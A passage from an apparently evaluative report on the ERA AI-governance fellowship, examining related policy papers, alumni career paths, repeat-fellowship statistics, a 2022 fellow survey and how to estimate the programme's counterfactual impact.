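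Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with a well-known index from 2024, which was also based on ratings of tasks by an AI model and by people. Schaal takes this as support for the method. But the older index measures what a particular generation of AI could do, while Schaal's is meant to measure something more permanent, so the theory seems to add less if the two agree closely. Only later data can show whether Schaal's index stays accurate for longer.

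The scoring also has problems. No human checked the new ratings, and one of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks. It also rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which helps explain why pharmacy technicians ended up near the top. The paper describes the link between wages and hard-to-explain knowledge as positive in some places and negative in others. This is probably because a high score means that a job needs little such knowledge, but readers have to work that out themselves.

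### Use by governments, companies and other researchers

No government or company is known to have adopted a proposal from any of these five papers. The UN paper comes closest to having a visible follow-up. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The first dialogue was due to open in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel was due to present its first assessment there, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026).

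A panel and a forum fit the advice to build consensus before trying to regulate. But the UN Secretary-General had first proposed the advisory body behind both ideas in 2020, three years before Hausenloy and Dennis wrote their paper, and other researchers had already called for an AI version of the IPCC. Hausenloy and Dennis were unenthusiastic about that model, warning that it could draw scarce experts away from other work. Dennis later advised the UN University centre that published the paper, according to UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis*, but this connection is not evidence that the paper changed UN policy.

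*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers share a set of black-box, grey-box and white-box access tiers. This too is very close to what Charnock and colleagues wanted. But both could easily have got the terms from earlier work, including a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper, one of Charnock's co-authors.

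*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the same subject as the fellows' paper and explains in more detail how to divide verification into smaller goals, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses. The fellows weren't the first to work on this subject. Wasil and colleagues mention a forthcoming RAND report on the same question and thank the researcher Mauricio Baker for two suggestions that were also going into Baker's own report, so other researchers had some influence on the fellows' paper.

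## Where former fellows went and what is known about the programme's effect

ERA names 27 former fellows on its alumni page, out of more than 200 people it says it has supported. Eleven of the 27 are at four organisations: GovAI has four, the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests frontier models) has three, and RAND and the Institute for Law & AI have two each. Most of the rest work at other think tanks, research groups and universities.

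ERA's list includes only people who are "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", so it leaves out anyone who left the field. It doesn't give their years or tracks, but ERA's other pages show that at least five were governance fellows: Catherine Brewer in 2022, Claire Dennis and Iyngkarran Kumar in 2023, and Edward Kembery and Duncan McClements in 2024. Tom Reed was on the technical governance track. Others, such as Pauline Kuss at the Institute for Law & AI, now work at governance organisations but could have been on any track. Oscar Delaney and Moritz von Knebel, who are also listed, were research managers in 2023, so they had more time with ERA than an ordinary fellow gets.

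### Five careers

Dennis's career is the best documented. According to UNU-CPR, she had been a US diplomat and a consultant in the UN Secretary-General's executive office. She came to ERA straight from a master's degree at Princeton. After the fellowship she looked for work at the UN and in the US government, then became a research scholar at GovAI. She was still on GovAI's *Team* page in August 2025.

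One ERA page gives Dennis's employer as Microsoft in her profile and as GovAI in the list of names. Microsoft is probably her current employer, because the profile describes the GovAI job as a past one. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists Microsoft among the places its scholars went that year, but doesn't name the scholars.

The profile also credits Dennis with having "led the International Report on AI Safety", but Yoshua Bengio leads that report, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). ERA seems to have confused the report with *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, a paper that Dennis co-led.

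Brewer joined the 2022 fellowship after a year of studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and researched how governments might use AI for surveillance. They spent the next summer as a fellow at GovAI and joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as a Program Associate in July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Catherine Brewer*. They are now an Associate Program Officer for AI governance and policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Catherine Brewer*.

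Brewer therefore works for ERA's main funder, but there is no sign that they were involved in its grants to ERA, and the 2024 and 2025 awards came under a different programme. The funder's biography of Brewer mentions GovAI and Oxford's student AI safety group but not ERA, so a count of ERA alumni based on employers' websites would miss them.

Kumar had a degree in physics and computer science and had been studying technical AI safety before he spent summer 2023 on the governance track, modelling how an advanced AI system might carry out a cyberattack. He then became a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute, which forecasts the effects of AI, and ERA now lists him at GovAI. In a testimonial for ERA, he made one of the most direct claims by any alumnus about the fellowship's effect, saying it was "highly likely" that he wouldn't have had the research assistant job without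 it.

Much less is known about Kembery and Jai Patel. ERA lists Kembery at GovAI and Patel at the UK AI Security Institute, but gives no dates or job titles, and it is the only known source for either post. Kembery's post at GovAI could be a permanent job, a one-year scholarship or a three-month fellowship. The 11 research scholars GovAI welcomed in 2025 include Reed but not Kembery. ERA lists Reed at the UK AI Security Institute, and without dates it's hard to tell which job came later.

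### ERA as a route to other fellowships

Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, not just the success stories, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* Among other things, he looked at how many had done another fellowship before or afterwards. Besides ERA and GovAI, the larger programmes were MATS, which mostly trains technical researchers; Pivotal, which also runs research projects; and Talos, which places people in policy jobs.

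| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All eight except ERA | 581 | 83 (14.3%) | 61 (10.5%) |

The last row comes from adding up Clay's figures for the other eight programmes. If ERA's alumni had gone on to further fellowships at the same rate as everyone else's, there would have been about nine of them rather than 17. (The nine programmes add up to 665 people, not 647, presumably because some people did two of them and appear twice.)

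ERA is less unusual than this comparison suggests. MATS is by far the largest programme and few of its alumni do another fellowship, which lowers the average. Without MATS, the rate for the others is 12.7%, and Talos's rate is close to ERA's.

Clay also counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, in either direction. This ties with the link between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, as the strongest in the data. Eight of the ERA alumni had done a fellowship beforehand, so at least five of the 13 must have gone from ERA to GovAI, as Brewer did.

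ERA takes many beginners, and two months is a short time to change careers, so a second fellowship may be a reasonable next step. One reader suggested thinking of a fellowship as money and mentorship for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. On that view, a place at GovAI is a good result. But a person may also apply for a second fellowship because the first didn't lead to a job. Clay thought so many repeat fellowships didn't "feel enormously efficient", and another reader wondered whether people came back mainly for the funding.

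Clay's figures don't show what happened to the 17 people next, so they can't settle this. If most of them had permanent jobs within a year or so, the stepping-stone reading would be more plausible. The figures also combine ERA's tracks and early cohorts. The GovAI link suggests that governance fellows made a good share of the moves, but a technical or biosecurity fellow could also have gone to GovAI.

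The sample is another weakness. Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who Clay estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field have less reason to mention it. Alumni may also be less likely to list a junior fellowship once they have done a more senior one, so Clay may have missed some who moved on from ERA.

Clay's preliminary estimate is that about 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still work in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. When a reader asked how Clay had defined AI safety work, Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that it was a matter of "eyeballing it a bit". Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of alumni work at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams.

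GovAI uses a stricter measure for its own fellowship and reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI has also built a database of its alumni's careers. ERA hasn't published a comparable figure for its governance fellows.

### The impact evaluation

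In July 2023, Shiralkar announced a series of posts about the fellowship, including an impact evaluation, which the team planned to publish in full by the end of September. In the theory of change that followed, ERA said it was tracking its results against a more rigorous set of internal targets and would give details in the evaluation. But in the last post of the series, ERA said only that it was doing the evaluation in-house and "might publish it in the future". Searches in early December 2026 found no published evaluation.

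ERA may have shown its results to Open Philanthropy, which assessed the programme before funding it. When ERA advertised jobs in September 2025, it claimed "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of more than 120 researchers, but gave no figures for that impact. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. One of the jobs involved developing "impact assessment frameworks", so ERA was apparently still working out how to measure this two years after announcing the evaluation.

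The closest thing to a published result is an estimate in ERA's 2023 theory of change that roughly 80% of its earlier fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including building up the field, and that about 60% were doing direct research. ERA based this on personal contact and "rough googling", and called its confidence low. Most of those fellows were still studying for degrees, so it was too early to say much about their careers. The estimate also covers people who worked on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

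ERA also published profiles of six alumni but warned that they weren't a representative sample. Charlie Harrison, who studied whether protests could slow AI development, was unsure about staying in the field but thought working on existential risk was now much more viable. Sarah Weiler, a nuclear fellow, got a research collaboration that she believed would have been very unlikely without the fellowship.

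### What fellows said in 2022

Better evidence comes from 2022, when the fellowship still belonged to CERI. It ran a joint survey with similar summer programmes at Stanford and in Switzerland, which together took nearly 80 fellows. The organisers sent out questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. Sixty-eight people answered at least one, but only 20 completed all three.

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate was around 0.8 at the start and didn't measurably rise by the end. The Swiss fellows started with lower estimates and changed them more, in both directions.

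The programmes may still have affected people's plans, because the number had little room to rise. CERI had picked 24 fellows from about 650 applications and probably favoured people who were already committed. About two thirds of the fellows in a similar programme at the University of Chicago were new to the subject, and the organiser saw a dramatic increase in how important they thought it was. A fellow can also learn a lot, or get a better job, without becoming any more determined to stay in the field.

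The survey also asked what fellows would have done if they had been rejected. The most common answers were:

- an internship unrelated to existential risk
- research or study on their own
- nothing to do with their careers
- a job in effective altruism unrelated to existential risk

So without the programmes, many of the fellows would have spent the summer quite differently. This is some of the best evidence that the programmes had an effect, but it covers only a few months. Someone who spends a summer at an ordinary internship can still apply for a governance job the next year.

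Fellows ranked networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs among the most valuable parts of the programmes. They rated their gain in research skills slightly above what they would expect from an academic internship, but on average they felt no more comfortable taking on a big research project than before. This mismatch may be because some had been overconfident and discovered how hard research is, or because they overrated what they had learned.

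The networking results are clearer. Fellows who attended in person left with about ten other fellows they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about four for remote fellows. Those who met in person for only part of the summer got most of that benefit. This partly answers the consultant's question about which features of ERA's programme mattered. Meeting in person seems to help, but a full summer in Cambridge may not be necessary.

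The results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group of rejected applicants. Most fellows didn't complete all three questionnaires, so only 25 of the 50 final ones could be matched to a first one. The survey's author had been involved with CERI since 2021 and had helped design its application process, but hadn't run the fellowship day to day. The survey covers all subjects, so it can't show whether governance fellows felt differently.

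### The 2024 argument about AI alumni

ERA narrowed the fellowship to AI in March 2024. Asked why it was dropping the other subjects, it cited Cambridge's strong community of AI researchers and the success of its own AI alumni. As evidence of that success, it noted that four of the six people it had profiled had gone on to AI safety projects, though it had said those profiles weren't representative.

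Von Knebel, who had managed the governance fellows in 2023, didn't think their success was a good reason to drop the other subjects. The AI fellows had been more senior on average, some with several years of work experience, and there had been more of them. AI jobs had also multiplied. Von Knebel was still proud of what the governance fellows had done, and thought that helping some of them find jobs might have been the most useful part of the role.

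The number of people in non-technical AI safety work, which includes governance, grew from about 100 to 500 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Technical staff doubled, from 300 to 600. A governance fellow looking for work in 2025 therefore had a much better chance than one in 2022, even if the fellowship itself had not improved.

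The other critic, a former research manager for climate change, questioned whether AI fellows had done better at all. There had been only seven climate fellows, and just three had been available for work for more than three months, so there was little to compare. In one of the non-AI subjects, 75% of the 2022 fellows had since found jobs or PhD places related to AI risk, which, if correct, means that fellows in other subjects could also go into AI.

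This critic also thought that many AI fellows might have got their jobs anyway, and knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. Even if a fellow got a job because of ERA, the next candidate might have been only slightly worse. Fellows in other subjects tended to come from outside the field, so the programme might have changed their careers more, though less predictably.

Despite this, the climate manager leaned towards the change because there were more openings for junior people in AI, and a fellowship can't do much for someone who has no job to go to. That seems a better argument than ERA's, because it doesn't depend on six profiles.

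### What would have happened anyway

ERA's published figures don't help much in estimating how many people the fellowship has added to the field. Suppose that 80 of 100 former fellows work in the field, but 70 would have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship would then have added 10 people, not 80.

In the 2022 survey, fellows starting the programme put their chance of a long career in the field at about 80%. If those guesses were right, ERA's later estimate that 80% of alumni were still doing relevant work is roughly what you would expect from a programme with no effect on whether people stay. But the guesses may have been too optimistic, and fellows made them after winning a place, which could have raised their hopes. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because a five-year career is a higher bar than being in the field a year or so later.

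A fellowship can help people enter a field sooner or do the same job better, even if it does not change where they end up. A count of alumni still in the field would not measure either benefit. One 2023 fellow told ERA that the fellowship "significantly fast-tracked my path into AI governance". Starting a year earlier has some value, particularly in a field that changes so quickly.

ERA could estimate its effect on careers much better by also following the people it turned down. In 2023 it interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, which leaves 49 who came fairly close. If the fellows and the rejected interviewees now have similar careers, ERA probably made little difference, but if the fellows are well ahead, it may have made a large one. The fellows might be ahead partly because ERA tried to choose the stronger candidates, though comparing only people just above and just below the cut-off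 would reduce this problem. To study governance alone, ERA would have to combine several years, because with ten people in each group, a result of eight against six could easily be luck.

ERA's effect is harder to judge for its more recent fellows, some of whom already had substantial experience. In the summer 2026 governance group, according to ERA, Anastasia Gnatenko had spent a decade at Google, Yolanda Jinxin Ma had spent nearly as long at the UN Development Programme, and Miguel Guerrero had advised the office of Spain's prime minister on AI. Matthew Ball had already done AI governance research through two other programmes. Such fellows may have more influence after the fellowship than an undergraduate would, but they were also more likely to find good jobs without it.
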